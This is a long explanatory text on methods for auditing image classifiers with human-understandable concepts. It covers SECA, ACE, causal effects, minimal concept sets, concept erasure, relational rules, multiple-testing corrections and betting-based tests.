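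For vehicles, there is only slight evidence of the expected shift towards the background. "Road" appeared in the list, but its V of 0.32 was well below that of the light.

The shift was clearer for the fish. After further training, the results included water for sharks (0.70); human faces (0.65) and grass (0.58) for tench, which anglers hold up for the camera; and plates for lobsters (0.35). According to the paper, such concepts were not relevant for the original network, but its own results for that network list water at 0.60 and white plates at 0.31. The network seems to have relied on the background from the start, and more so after further training.

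The researchers also compared Inception V3 with VGG16 on the fish. The two models shared seven of their ten highest-scoring concepts, though in a different order. Shark fins and tench heads mattered more for Inception V3, while the shark's head mattered more for VGG16.

### SECA and ACE

Balayn and colleagues compared SECA only with ACE, the program that groups image segments by their activations. Since ACE's groups have no names, they looked at ten patches from each group and named a concept if it appeared in at least five. Often the patches shared only a colour. For ambulances, ACE's groups included "black", "black or grey tyre" and "orange or red". The last group probably shows the stripes, which SECA identified by name. ACE found no combinations and nothing about absent concepts.

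The comparison favours SECA in several ways. People described 300 photographs per task for SECA, while ACE ran without human help. The same researchers also named ACE's groups, and Soilis used the minimum settings that ACE's developers suggest.

Soilis points out that the two methods also measure different things. SECA identifies concepts that distinguish an ambulance from a van, while ACE identifies concepts that raise the score for "ambulance", which in the original network competes with 999 other classes. "Black" had the highest possible TCAV score for ambulances, but its V was only 0.09 because it was salient in 83 percent of ambulances and 75 percent of vans. Both results can be correct if the network uses black tyres and bumpers to recognise vehicles in general. SECA can also report such shared concepts, but only in a separate count of how often each concept is salient in each class.

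ACE did better on the fish task, where it found lobster claws, lobster bodies and white dishes for the original network, much as SECA did. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) credits ACE with promising results on understandability, but argues that automatic methods tend to favour either understandable concepts or faithful importance scores at the expense of the other. ACE's vague colours in the other tasks may therefore be due as much to those networks as to the method. Soilis suspected that the pedestrian network, which has only two classes, had less varied activations for ACE to group.

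### How many photographs and how much detail

To find out how many photographs SECA needs, Balayn and colleagues annotated 800 for each task. They treated the results from a random 400 as the reference and compared them with the results from 20 to 400 of the remaining photographs, repeating this ten times. With 100 photographs, SECA found all the concepts that had a V above 0.4 in the reference. With 300, it found nearly all those above 0.2, and V differed from the reference by 0.026 on average. Whether it found concepts below 0.2 depended on the sample.

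Three hundred photographs are therefore enough for stable results, at least with two or three classes. The results could still be wrong, because any systematic error in the maps or the annotations would also affect the reference used in the test. According to Soilis, a trained annotator took three to five hours to annotate 300 photographs.

The choice of words affects the results more than a few extra photographs do. Balayn and colleagues described the fish pictures at three levels of detail:

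| Level | Examples of results (V) |
|---|---|
| Whole animal and "background" | lobster 0.95, tench 0.92, lobster AND background 0.89 |
| Body parts and broad kinds of background | tench body 0.89, lobster claw 0.85, water 0.70, food 0.46 |
| Specific background objects | face 0.65, grass 0.58, plate 0.35 |

Grouping colours more broadly made no real difference, probably because people distinguish few colours when they annotate.

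It makes sense to annotate in fine detail and merge concepts later with OR, because splitting "background" into grass and water later would require going back to the photographs. An invented example shows why merging the shark's parts made them score higher than the background. Suppose an ambulance's cross, light and stripe are each salient in a different 30 of 100 ambulance photographs and in no van photographs. Each part has a V of 0.42, while a background tree that is salient in 50 ambulance photographs and no van photographs has a V of 0.58. The tree scores higher than any single part, but "cross OR light OR stripe" applies to 90 ambulance photographs and has a V of 0.90.

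### Crowd workers and trained annotators

In the experiments described so far, the researchers annotated the photographs themselves. They then had crowd workers annotate the fish pictures and compared the resulting concepts with their own. Precision is the share of the crowd's concepts that matched one of the researchers', and recall is the share of the researchers' concepts that the crowd also found:

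| Level of detail | Precision | Recall | Average error in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At the finest level, more than half of the crowd's concepts had no match. Balayn and colleagues argue that this is mostly a measurement problem, because the program matched the two vocabularies by word similarity and missed many concepts that had different names. Where the researchers had written "shellfish" and "sauce", the workers had written "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid". The workers were often more precise, distinguishing the shark's dorsal fin from its tail fin where the researchers had only "fin". But they overlooked some small background objects, such as lemons and corn.

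The large error at the coarse level has a similar cause. The researchers merged their own concepts but not the workers', so they compared "lobster" with a claw or a leg.

This explanation is plausible, and the crowd did find the water, the grass and the plates. But the researchers did not match the concepts by hand and recalculate the figures, so nobody knows how much of the gap it accounts for. A split vocabulary is also a problem for an auditor. If workers use six words for the flashing light and the program fails to merge them, the auditor sees six weak concepts instead of one strong one. Later methods replace the crowd with vision-language models, but they still have to merge different words for the same concept.

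### Association is not use

SECA measures whether a concept tends to be salient when the network predicts a certain class. It does not remove the concept from a photograph and check whether the prediction changes. Balayn and colleagues rely on saliency maps to connect concepts to predictions, since annotators describe only the areas that influenced the network.

How far one can trust these results depends on the maps. Even if the maps marked areas at random, annotators would find stripes on ambulances more often than on vans, because ambulances have more stripes, and V could still be high. A good control would be to have people annotate randomly marked areas of the same photographs and see whether the scores drop. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) have published their code on a companion page and offer the data on request, so other researchers could try this.

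In existing experiments, further training changed the top concept for ambulances from the stripe to the light, even though the photographs came from the same collection. The difference is too large to be due to chance in sampling, so the maps must carry some information about the network.

Even with a good map, annotators have to guess which property mattered. In some pedestrian photographs, only part of the hair was marked, and the annotators wrote "long hair" or "short hair". Soilis acknowledges that the annotators may have introduced the idea of length, and that the network may not have responded to it at all.

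Combinations need particular caution because a pair can score highly when only one of its concepts is informative. Suppose a stripe is salient in 70 of 100 ambulances and 20 of 100 vans, as before, and a window is salient in 80 percent of both. If the two are independent within each class, "stripe AND window" is true for 56 ambulances and 16 vans. The pair's V is 0.42, even though the window does not help distinguish ambulances from vans.

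Many of the published combinations do not score clearly higher than their best member does alone. For the original vehicle network, the stripe scored 0.50 alone, 0.50 with a window, 0.46 with the side of the vehicle and 0.44 with a tyre. Balayn and colleagues emphasise that the side of a vehicle points to an ambulance when it occurs with a stripe and to a van when it occurs with a chassis. But the stripe alone already points to an ambulance, and in Soilis's results the underside of the vehicle scored higher alone (0.30) than with the side (0.27). An auditor should take a combination seriously only if it scores clearly higher than each of its members. The stamps with a colour and a time meet this criterion, but most of the vehicle pairs do not.

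NOT is also easy to misread. "NOT stripe" means that no annotator found a stripe in a marked area, but there may still be a stripe elsewhere in the photograph. In one example, the men's photographs were stamped with a date and time and the women's with only a date, so "day" should not have distinguished men from women. It nevertheless had a V of 0.24, apparently because the maps often left the date unmarked on the women's photographs. On those photographs, the maps marked the place where the men's photographs had the time, which suggests that the network was detecting whether a time was there. Reading "NOT day" as "there is no date" would have been wrong for many of these photographs. Annotators would have to look at the whole image to find out whether a stripe is missing.

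Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully test whether the explanations are complete. They used trained annotators in the main experiments so that disagreements over wording wouldn't confuse the results. They describe their evaluation as one of the most comprehensive at the time, but note that it covers only tasks with two or three classes. A classifier for several hundred bird species would probably need far more annotated photographs, because wings, beaks and branches appear in photographs of many species.

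## Sets of concepts that are sufficient or necessary for a prediction

To find out whether the ambulance classifier needs the stripe, an auditor has to remove only the stripe and run the classifier again. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gave an early definition of what this experiment measures.

### From association to cause

They give the example of a dataset in which cars and bicycles often appear together. A classifier trained on it may still recognise bicycles by the bicycle alone, so editing out the cars hardly changes its output. But a method that looks only for associations can still list "car" as a reason for predicting "bicycle".

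The causal concept effect of a concept C is:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

In this formula, f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and E is the average over images. The expression do(C = 1) means putting the concept into every image, rather than selecting the images that already contain it. Suppose the average probability of "ambulance" is 60 percent when every vehicle has blue sky behind it, and 45 percent when the same vehicles have grey sky behind them. The effect of blue sky is then 0.15.

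Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour. Changing a bar's colour did not change the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. But TCAV, which scores one concept at a time, gave colour the highest possible score of 1.0.

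Changing one concept in a photograph is harder than repainting an artificial bar, so the researchers trained an image generator to produce pairs of images that differ in a single concept. The generator learns from the same biased photographs as the classifier, so it may add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. The researchers expect the generator to reduce the problem but not remove it. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while all others stay the same, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other, such as "day" and "night".

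Averaging can also obscure the effects of concepts that matter only in combination. In the pedestrian photographs with coloured stamps, where colour and time identify the class only when combined, turning every stamp yellow would produce as many predictions of "woman" as turning every stamp white. The average causal effect of yellow is therefore zero, even though every prediction depends on the colour. To detect this dependence, an auditor has to change several concepts together and record the result for each image.

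### Minimal sets

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for two kinds of concept sets for each image. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts sufficient for the prediction, meaning that the classifier gives the same answer when these concepts stay and all others are removed. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the answer. Both kinds must be minimal, so that no smaller set within them would qualify.

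Suppose a photograph shows a cross, a flashing light and blue sky, which add 3, 2 and 2 points to the ambulance score. The van score is always 4.5.

| Concepts left in the image | Ambulance score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cross, light and sky | 7 | Ambulance |
| Cross and light | 5 | Ambulance |
| Cross and sky | 5 | Ambulance |
| Light and sky | 4 | Van |
| Cross | 3 | Van |
| Light or sky | 2 | Van |
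| None | 0 | Van |

The minimal sufficient sets are {cross, light} and {cross, sky}. The minimal contrastive sets are {cross} and {light, sky}. Canizales and colleagues call contrastive sets necessary, but only the cross is strictly necessary here, because either the light or the sky is sufficient alongside it.

An auditor who removed one concept at a time would conclude that only the cross matters, because the light and the sky can replace each other. With the sets, the auditor would see that the classifier is faulty, because it recognises an ambulance without a flashing light only in good weather.

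### Erasing a concept from the activations

Editing hundreds of concepts out of every photograph would be impractical, so Canizales and colleagues erase them from the activations instead. They use CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and texts into vectors, with matching images and texts close together. They get a vector for "cross" without example pictures or annotators, by inserting the word into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a cross", and averaging the resulting vectors.

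The classifier's activations, z, have a different format from CLIP's vectors, so the researchers fit a linear map, Wz + d, that brings the activations for each training image as close as possible to CLIP's vector for that image. After erasing concepts in CLIP's space, they use a second map to convert the result back into the classifier's format. The last part of the classifier then makes a prediction from the converted result.

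The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is negative when the image's vector points away from the concept's.

Erasing a concept means reducing its strength to zero without changing the others. The researchers' own procedure, orthogonal erasure, uses this formula:

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t), with G = CᵀC

Here z is the image's vector in CLIP's space and r is the edited vector. The columns of C are the concept vectors, so Cᵀz lists the image's current score for each concept. The list t contains the desired scores, which are 0 for erased concepts and the current values for all others. G measures how much the concept vectors overlap, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a kind of inverse that exists even if some concept vectors duplicate others. The edited vector r is the closest vector to z that has the desired scores.

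For example, let the vector for "cross" be (1, 0), the vector for "light" (0.6, 0.8) and the image's vector (2, 1). The image scores 2 for each concept. Subtracting the cross component leaves (0, 1), which lowers the cross score to 0 but also lowers the light score to 0.8. The formula gives (0, 2.5), which lowers the cross score to 0 and keeps the light score at 2.

The researchers compared this procedure with two existing ones. SPLiCE rebuilds the image's vector from a few concepts and leaves out the unwanted ones. LEACE changes the vectors so that no linear classifier can detect the unwanted concept.

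### Searching for the sets

A vocabulary of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, and testing whether even one of them is sufficient can take too long. Strictly speaking, a set is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts are present, so testing a set of ten would mean checking 2²⁹⁰ combinations of the other 290.

Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original. If the prediction stays the same when all other concepts are erased, it also stays the same when only some of them are, so a single run of the classifier is enough.

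The assumption holds in the example above, where every concept adds points. But suppose the photograph also shows a roof rack, which subtracts 1 point. With everything else erased, {cross, light} scores 5 and passes the test. Restoring the roof rack lowers the score to 4 and changes the prediction to "van".

The researchers tested how often this happens by restoring up to ten random concepts, one after another, to common sufficient sets. The prediction stayed the same in 53 to 99 percent of the checks, depending on the classifier and the images. Many sets are therefore sufficient only when most other concepts are missing.

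Contrastive sets are more reliable, because the program directly checks that erasing the set changes the prediction. The researchers also prove that the definition of a minimal contrastive set does not depend on monotonicity. However, one of their programs shrinks a set by dropping one concept at a time, and without monotonicity it could stop at a set that still contains a smaller valid one.

The search also uses a duality. Under monotonicity, every sufficient set shares at least one concept with every contrastive set. Otherwise, erasing the contrastive set would leave the sufficient set intact, so the prediction would have to both change and stay the same.

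In the three-concept example, the program starts by erasing all three concepts, which changes the prediction to "van". It then shrinks this set to {light, sky}. Next it keeps only the light, one of the concepts in that set. The prediction is again "van", so the program shrinks the erased set, {cross, sky}, to {cross}. Any sufficient set must therefore contain the cross and either the light or the sky. The program tests {cross, light} and {cross, sky}, finds that both are sufficient, and stops because no other candidates remain.

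### From one image to many

To explain a class rather than a single image, the researchers take images that share a behaviour, such as "trucks that the classifier mistakes for something else", and count how many of them each set applies to. This gives a histogram of sets, in which each concept has a plus or minus sign for its strength.

The signs would help with the coloured stamps. In the imaginary layer that multiplies colour by time, erasing either concept reduces the score for "woman" to zero, so only the two together are sufficient. Half of the women's photographs would yield {yellow +, time +} and the other half {yellow −, time −}. The auditor could read the full rule from these two entries instead of guessing it.

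The experiments covered five classifiers: CLIP itself, and two versions each of the standard networks ResNet18 and VGG19. One version of each network classified the animals and objects in the RIVAL-10 collection, while the other classified types of land in EuroSAT's satellite images. The vocabularies contained 150 to 300 common words. Most images had far too many valid sets for anyone to read. These are averages per image for orthogonal erasure, using a program that tests every set found for one image on all the others:

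| Images | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, recognised correctly (ResNet18) | 548 | 1,602 |
| Trucks, misclassified (ResNet18) | 88 | 46 |
| Cats, recognised correctly (VGG19) | 714 | 337 |
| Lakes, mistaken for pasture (VGG19) | 10,234 | 665 |

A few sets were much more common than the rest. In each of these four cases, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer sets that together applied to every image. When the researchers split the images in half, the most common sets were mostly the same in both halves. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than longer sets did. This is partly expected, because a longer set has more concepts and signs that must match.

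Some common sets are not very informative. For CLIP, {reptile +} was sufficient for 94 percent of the correctly recognised frogs, and for ResNet18, {taxi +} was sufficient for 86 percent of the cars. The researchers had removed words that were too similar to the class names, but an auditor still learns little from the resemblance between cars and taxis.

The method also finds no explanation when the vocabulary is too small. With 150 words, erasing the entire vocabulary changed CLIP's prediction for at least 75 percent of the RIVAL-10 images. For the rest, the prediction stayed the same even with all the listed concepts erased.

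To look for spurious correlations, the researchers had the language model Gemini 3 Pro label each concept as relevant or irrelevant to the class. Most classifiers relied more on relevant concepts, but many sets mixed the two. This test measures how well the sets match expectations, so it can only point out suspicious ones. With VGG19, for example, {jacket +} was sufficient for 88 percent of the satellite images of annual crops, and {memorial +} for 90 percent. The images presumably show no jackets, so these words probably do not describe what the classifier detected. Canizales and colleagues suggest that the map between the network and CLIP, rather than the network itself, may explain VGG19's poor results.

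### Relations between concepts

A set does not describe how its concepts are arranged. A face's eyes, nose and mouth are the same set even if their positions are swapped. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) developed CoReX to find rules about positions, such as "it is a teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle".

CoReX uses concept relevance propagation to find the groups of activations that contributed most to each prediction, and treats each group as a concept. It outlines each concept's position in the image and records spatial relations, such as "above", "right of" or "overlaps". An inductive logic program then searches for rules that cover the images the classifier assigned to one class but not those it assigned to the other. A person has to name the concepts by looking at examples. The rule about the spout applies only to teapots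 that face right, so explaining how the classifier handles other teapots requires further rules.

The rules agreed with the classifiers on at least 98.6 percent of the images. This is less impressive because the researchers seem to have measured agreement on the same images from which the program learned the rules, and the program can list images individually if no general rule covers them.

A second test is more informative. Finzel and colleagues first switched off the irrelevant concepts, then also those that appeared in the rules. They measured the effect on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1:

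| Task | Irrelevant concepts off | Rule concepts also off |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or scrambled faces (test images) | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women or men (test images, rules for women) | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapots or vases (training images) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue (test images) | 0.94 | 0.94 |

For teapots, the rules included handles, spouts and lids, but the classifier did just as well without the concepts in the rules. The rules therefore matched its predictions but included no concepts it needed. For faces, the concepts clearly mattered, and so must their arrangement, because the two classes contained the same parts. In general, switching off a concept does not test a relation between concepts, so testing the teapot rule would require moving the spout.

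*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) instead builds dependencies between concepts into a classifier and tests it on ambulances and recreational vehicles. This approach does not help an auditor examine an existing network.

### Why one class rather than another

A set of concepts that is sufficient for "ambulance" may consist mostly of things that vans also have. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) encountered this problem with two similar dog breeds.

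The method first explains each class separately. It collects images that the network assigns to the class, weights the network's activations on them by their contribution to the class score, and factorises the weighted activations into four concepts. It illustrates each concept with small crops from the training images.

They then test whether the four concepts are sufficient by stacking one crop of each into a new image. To make the test harder, they use only crops where the network assigns neither the crop nor its source image to the class. ResNet50 still classified the combined image as the intended class for 911 of 1,000 ImageNet classes. In one case, it classified the four crops separately as a jack-o'-lantern, a volleyball, another volleyball and a horizontal bar, but the combination as a basketball with 96 percent confidence. Its confidence was still 87 percent with only a numbered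 jersey and feet on a hall floor. These results are good evidence that concepts can be sufficient together when none is sufficient alone, and the test does not require erasing anything. But it does not show that the concepts are necessary for the prediction, and a stack of crops looks unlike a normal photograph.

The test failed for the Alaskan malamute in a version of ResNet50 trained to resist small manipulations of the image. The network classified the combined crops as a Siberian husky, and the concepts for both breeds were mostly dog faces. Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore trained a linear classifier to separate the two breeds' activations, and factorised only those on the malamute's side of the boundary. The network classified the new combination as a malamute with 81 percent confidence, and three of the four concepts showed grass.

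To check whether grass mattered, they pasted a patch of it onto 128 images that the network had classified as huskies:

| Change to the image | Probability of husky | Probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| Grass patch | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Black patch | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Patch showing a tail | 16.2% | 15.5% |

The black patch shows that the grass has an effect beyond covering part of the image. But that effect is small, and the patch with the tail raised the probability of a malamute more, so the grass is probably a minor influence.

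Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, measure such differences directly. They take the concepts that CRAFT finds by factorising activations, and calculate how much each contributes to the margin between two class scores. In the last layer before the scores, this amounts to subtracting the concept's contribution to one score from its contribution to the other. An invented example:

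| Concept | Contribution to ambulance score | Contribution to van score | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Stripe | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Chassis | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The window is the most important concept for "ambulance" but hardly helps to distinguish ambulances from vans. The chassis adds to the ambulance score but favours "van" overall. The researchers found the same pattern with beagles and English foxhounds. One beagle concept counted strongly in favour of the foxhound, and another, important for beagles in general, made little difference to the choice between the breeds.

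Visser and colleagues tested the scores on 202 pairs of classes by removing the two highest-ranked concepts. This changed the margin more than removing random concepts. The scores also did better than the usual ranking by importance, especially for concepts that favoured the other class. Visser and colleagues recommend relying on the order and sign of the scores rather than their exact size, because the concepts only approximately reconstruct the activations. The scores are separate contributions that add up, so unlike the minimal sets, they don't show whether one concept can replace another.

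### Does erasing a concept remove only that concept?

The claim that a set of concepts is sufficient or necessary depends on clean erasure. Orthogonal erasure guarantees this only for the words in the vocabulary, and only in CLIP's space. If the vocabulary contains "sky" but not "daylight", erasing the sky may also remove some of the daylight. The edited vector then passes through a second, inexact map.

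Canizales and colleagues checked the result with concept detectors trained on a classifier's own activations. In images with wheels, the wheel detector's average reading was 0.92 before they erased "wheels" and 0.79 after. Erasing "ears", which did not appear in the images, also lowered the reading, to 0.84. Erasing "wheels" therefore left most of that concept in place, and erasing an unrelated concept caused more than half as large a drop.

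For VGG19, mapping the activations to CLIP and back without erasing anything lowered the strength of "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44. The images were supposed to contain no horns, so the detector may have been unreliable too.

The results also depend on the erasure method, even with the same classifier and images. For the cars that ResNet18 recognised correctly, the most common contrastive set under orthogonal erasure had six concepts and applied to 19 percent of the images. Under LEACE, {wheel +, barrier −} applied to 89 percent.

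The researchers also used an image generator to remove concepts from the photographs. For ships, they removed the sea and the freight. Erasing this pair from the activations had changed the prediction. Of all the edited images, 96 percent kept their original class. The activations still contained the removed concepts. The researchers attribute this to the network inferring them from context. A ship may be enough to activate "sea" even on a white background.

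A contrastive set containing "sky" therefore shows only that a particular change to the activations alters the prediction. That change may have removed more than the sky, so the set does not prove that the ambulance classifier will fail on a rainy day. If erasing "sky" has no effect, the classifier may still rely on the sky, because the erasure may have left most of it in place. Erasing random sets of words of the same size would show how often any change of this kind alters the prediction. If "sky" stands out from the random sets, the auditor can replace the blue sky in the photographs with a grey one and check whether the classifier still recognises the ambulances.

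## Testing a hypothesis and searching without one

An auditor who suspects that the blue sky behind an ambulance affects a classifier's prediction can test this by replacing the sky with a grey one. This kind of test is called validation. An auditor without a hypothesis first has to look for one, using a method that suggests what to test, and this search is called exploration.

| | Validation | Exploration |
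|---|---|---|
| What the auditor brings | A precise hypothesis, such as "the classifier uses blue sky to recognise ambulances" | A classifier and some photographs |
| What the method must return | A verdict, with the size of the effect and its uncertainty | A list of candidate concepts, the most promising first |
| What counts as an error | Confirming a concept the classifier does not use, or clearing one it does use | Leaving out a concept that matters, or burying it under false leads |

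The errors also have different consequences. A false confirmation might lead a team to replace thousands of training photographs unnecessarily. A false lead wastes only the time spent checking it, but if exploration leaves out an important concept, nobody will check that concept.

### Can one method do both?

The argument for using separate methods has five steps:

1. A fair test fixes the meaning of a concept in advance. If the auditor can change "blue sky" to "bright sky" or "sky or water" after seeing the results, some version will probably pass.
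2. A search has to cover concepts that nobody listed beforehand, so its vocabulary must stay open.
3. Every additional concept or combination is another chance of a false alarm, so someone testing should examine few.
4. Every concept left out is another chance of missing something, so someone searching should examine many.
5. A method has one vocabulary and one threshold for reporting a result, so whatever improves it for testing makes it worse for searching.

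TCAV, which tests chosen concepts, and ACE, which searches for unnamed ones, fit this picture.

The fifth step is the weak one because the same table of photographs and concepts can support two procedures. SECA's annotators choose their own words, so the vocabulary is fixed only once the table is complete. The auditor can then test one column chosen in advance, or rank all the columns and treat the top ones as leads. *SPELUNKA* (2026) builds a similar table for vision-language models without annotators. One model writes a caption for each image, another picks out the objects, descriptions and settings in the captions, and the table records which of these appear in each image's caption. The program then looks for associations nobody anticipated.

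A shared table still can't include what the annotators or the captions left out. It also doesn't help with the third step. An auditor who ranks thousands of columns and reports the best one as if it had been the only hypothesis will often report a chance result.

### 150 pairs by chance

The 78 concepts in SECA's pedestrian table form 3,003 pairs. If none of these pairs were related to the predicted class, about 0.05 × 3,003 ≈ 150 of them would still pass a test at the 5 percent level. An auditor who read only the ten strongest would see ten pairs that looked significant only by chance.

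SECA reduces the number of pairs by first discarding single concepts that fail the chi-square test. If 20 of the 78 concepts pass, they form only 190 pairs, and nine or ten of those would appear significant by chance.

However, this calculation assumes that the pairs are unrelated to the class, which is rarely true of a pair that contains an associated concept. In the invented example with 100 ambulances and 100 vans, "stripe AND window" has a chi-square of 34.7, far above the threshold of 3.84, even though only the stripe helps to tell the classes apart. The auditor should therefore ask whether the pair adds anything to its parts, and can find out by separating the photographs with a stripe from those without:

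| Photographs | Predicted class | Window | No window |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a stripe | Ambulance | 56 | 14 |
| With a stripe | Van | 16 | 4 |
| Without a stripe | Ambulance | 24 | 6 |
| Without a stripe | Van | 64 | 16 |

In both groups, 80 percent of the ambulances and 80 percent of the vans have a window, so chi-square is 0. By contrast, of the 200 pedestrian photographs with a yellow stamp, the 100 with a time all show women and the 100 without one all show men, so chi-square is 200, the highest possible value for 200 photographs.

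Two concepts can also both be informative without acting together. Suppose the classifier predicts "ambulance" for 10 percent of photographs with neither a stripe nor a light, 50 percent of those with one of them, and 90 percent of those with both. The odds of "ambulance" are then 1 to 9, 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. Each concept multiplies the odds by nine whether or not the other is present, so nothing suggests that they work in combination. If one concept alone had left the figure at 10 percent, the jump to 90 percent would be evidence that the classifier needs both. A statistician would fit this formula, in which "stripe" and "light" are 1 if the concept is salient and 0 if not:

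log odds of "ambulance" = a + b × stripe + c × light + d × stripe × light

The pair adds something beyond its parts if d differs from 0.

### Stricter thresholds and fresh photographs

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for many tests, divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm among all the pairs below 5 percent. For 3,003 pairs, this raises the chi-square threshold from 3.84 to about 18.5. With 300 photographs, a pair then needs a Cramér's V of 0.25 instead of 0.11. SECA's informal rule of ignoring scores under 0.2 would let through one or two unrelated pairs out of 3,003.

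Bonferroni's correction suits validation, but in exploration it discards many real but weak associations. A milder approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. At a rate of 5 percent, a list of 40 findings would contain about two false ones, which is acceptable if someone will check them all. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) controls this rate by comparing each concept with an artificial copy. The copy relates to the other concepts as the original does, but has no connection of its own with the class. A concept counts as important only if it clearly outperforms the copies.

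The auditor can also search half of the photographs, write down the ten best pairs, and test only those on the other half. With 150 photographs in each half, the threshold for V, corrected for ten tests, is 0.23, slightly lower than the 0.25 needed when testing every pair on all 300. But the search uses only half as many photographs, so a weak pair may never reach the top ten. The auditor can use the second half only once, because changing the pairs after seeing the results turns the test back into a search.

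Testing on new photographs guards against chance patterns in the sample, but not against a flaw shared by the whole collection. If coats always appear next to the stamped text, "coat" will pass the test in both halves of the collection.

### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, developed formal tests of whether a concept matters, including whether it adds to the others. The user chooses the concepts, typically about 20, and a vision-language model measures how much of each concept an image contains. There are three hypotheses to test:

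- Global: across all images, the prediction is independent of the concept.
- Global conditional: the prediction is independent of the concept once one knows the amounts of all the other concepts.
- Local conditional: for one image, taking the concept into account in addition to a chosen set of others does not change the distribution of the classifier's outputs.

For example, the prediction "dog" may be associated with sticks but independent of them once one knows about the tail and paws. The conditional test can also detect concepts that matter only in combination. With the coloured stamps, the global test would find no association between the colour and the prediction, but the conditional test should detect that the colour matters once one knows whether there is a time.

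Each test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the concept is irrelevant. The program starts with a wealth K of 1 and updates it after each bet:

K(t) = K(t − 1) × (1 + v × κ)

Here v is the share of its wealth that the program stakes, and κ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. For the global test, the program takes two images and swaps their amounts of the concept. If the concept is unrelated to the predictions, the swapped data look like the real data, and the payoff averages zero. If they are related, the program can learn from earlier images how real and swapped data differ, and its wealth tends to grow. For the conditional test, the program instead replaces the concept's amount with a random value typical of images with the same amounts of the other concepts.

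The program declares the concept important when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5 percent error rate. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor can therefore check after every image and stop as soon as the result is clear. Checking an ordinary chi-square test this often would produce too many false alarms.

If the program always stakes half its wealth and every bet has a payoff of 0.4, its wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per bet and passes the threshold of 20 after 17 bets. With a payoff of 0.1, it takes 62 bets. Teneggi and Sulam use this difference to rank concepts, since wealth should reach the threshold sooner when the connection is stronger. It did in their experiments, but they have not proved that it always will.

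The procedure raises the thresholds to control the false discovery rate for m concepts. The first concept's wealth must reach m/α, the second's m/(2α), the third's m/(3α), and so on. With 20 concepts, these thresholds are 400, 200 and about 133. Because wealth can grow exponentially, testing more hypotheses doesn't have to take many more images. With 3,003 hypotheses, the first threshold is 60,060, but a program whose wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per bet would still reach it after 61 bets.

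Teneggi and Sulam tried the tests on a network that counts coloured digits. They designed the images so that the number of green fives was related to the number of red threes only when orange threes were present. The local test correctly found that green fives mattered for the predicted number of red threes only in images with orange threes. Grad-CAM's saliency maps highlighted only the red threes. But the results depended on the settings. One version of the conditional test almost never found anything, and with only 100 images the ranking placed an irrelevant digit above the green fives.

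They also tested eight vision-language models on photographs of ten kinds of animal. For each animal, they ranked ten attributes it has and ten it lacks, then used the F1 score to compare the top ten with those it has. The global test scored 0.65, the conditional test 0.57 and a concept bottleneck model 0.53. The score measures agreement with expectations rather than fidelity to the classifier, since a classifier can also use the absence of an attribute.

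Like SECA's scores, the tests measure whether a concept is associated with the prediction, not whether the classifier uses it. Teneggi and Sulam point out that a prediction can depend statistically on a concept even if the concept's direction is at right angles to the classifier's weights.

### Cues that nobody suspected

None of these corrections helps if the decisive concept is missing from the list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as defective if adding the cue to images of other classes changed the prediction to that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if this happened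 less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class.

When the researchers knew the cue and tested for it, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but had trouble with the blur. To simulate an auditor who did not know the cue, they looked only at TCAV's scores for ordinary medical concepts. These scores did not differ significantly between the defective and the sound classifiers, so an auditor could not have used them to detect the defect.

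Saliency maps also highlighted the tag when it was in the image, even for classifiers that did not use it. For hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to a map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 for sound classifiers and from 0.65 to 0.81 for defective ones. An auditor could easily mistake a sound classifier's map for a defective classifier's.

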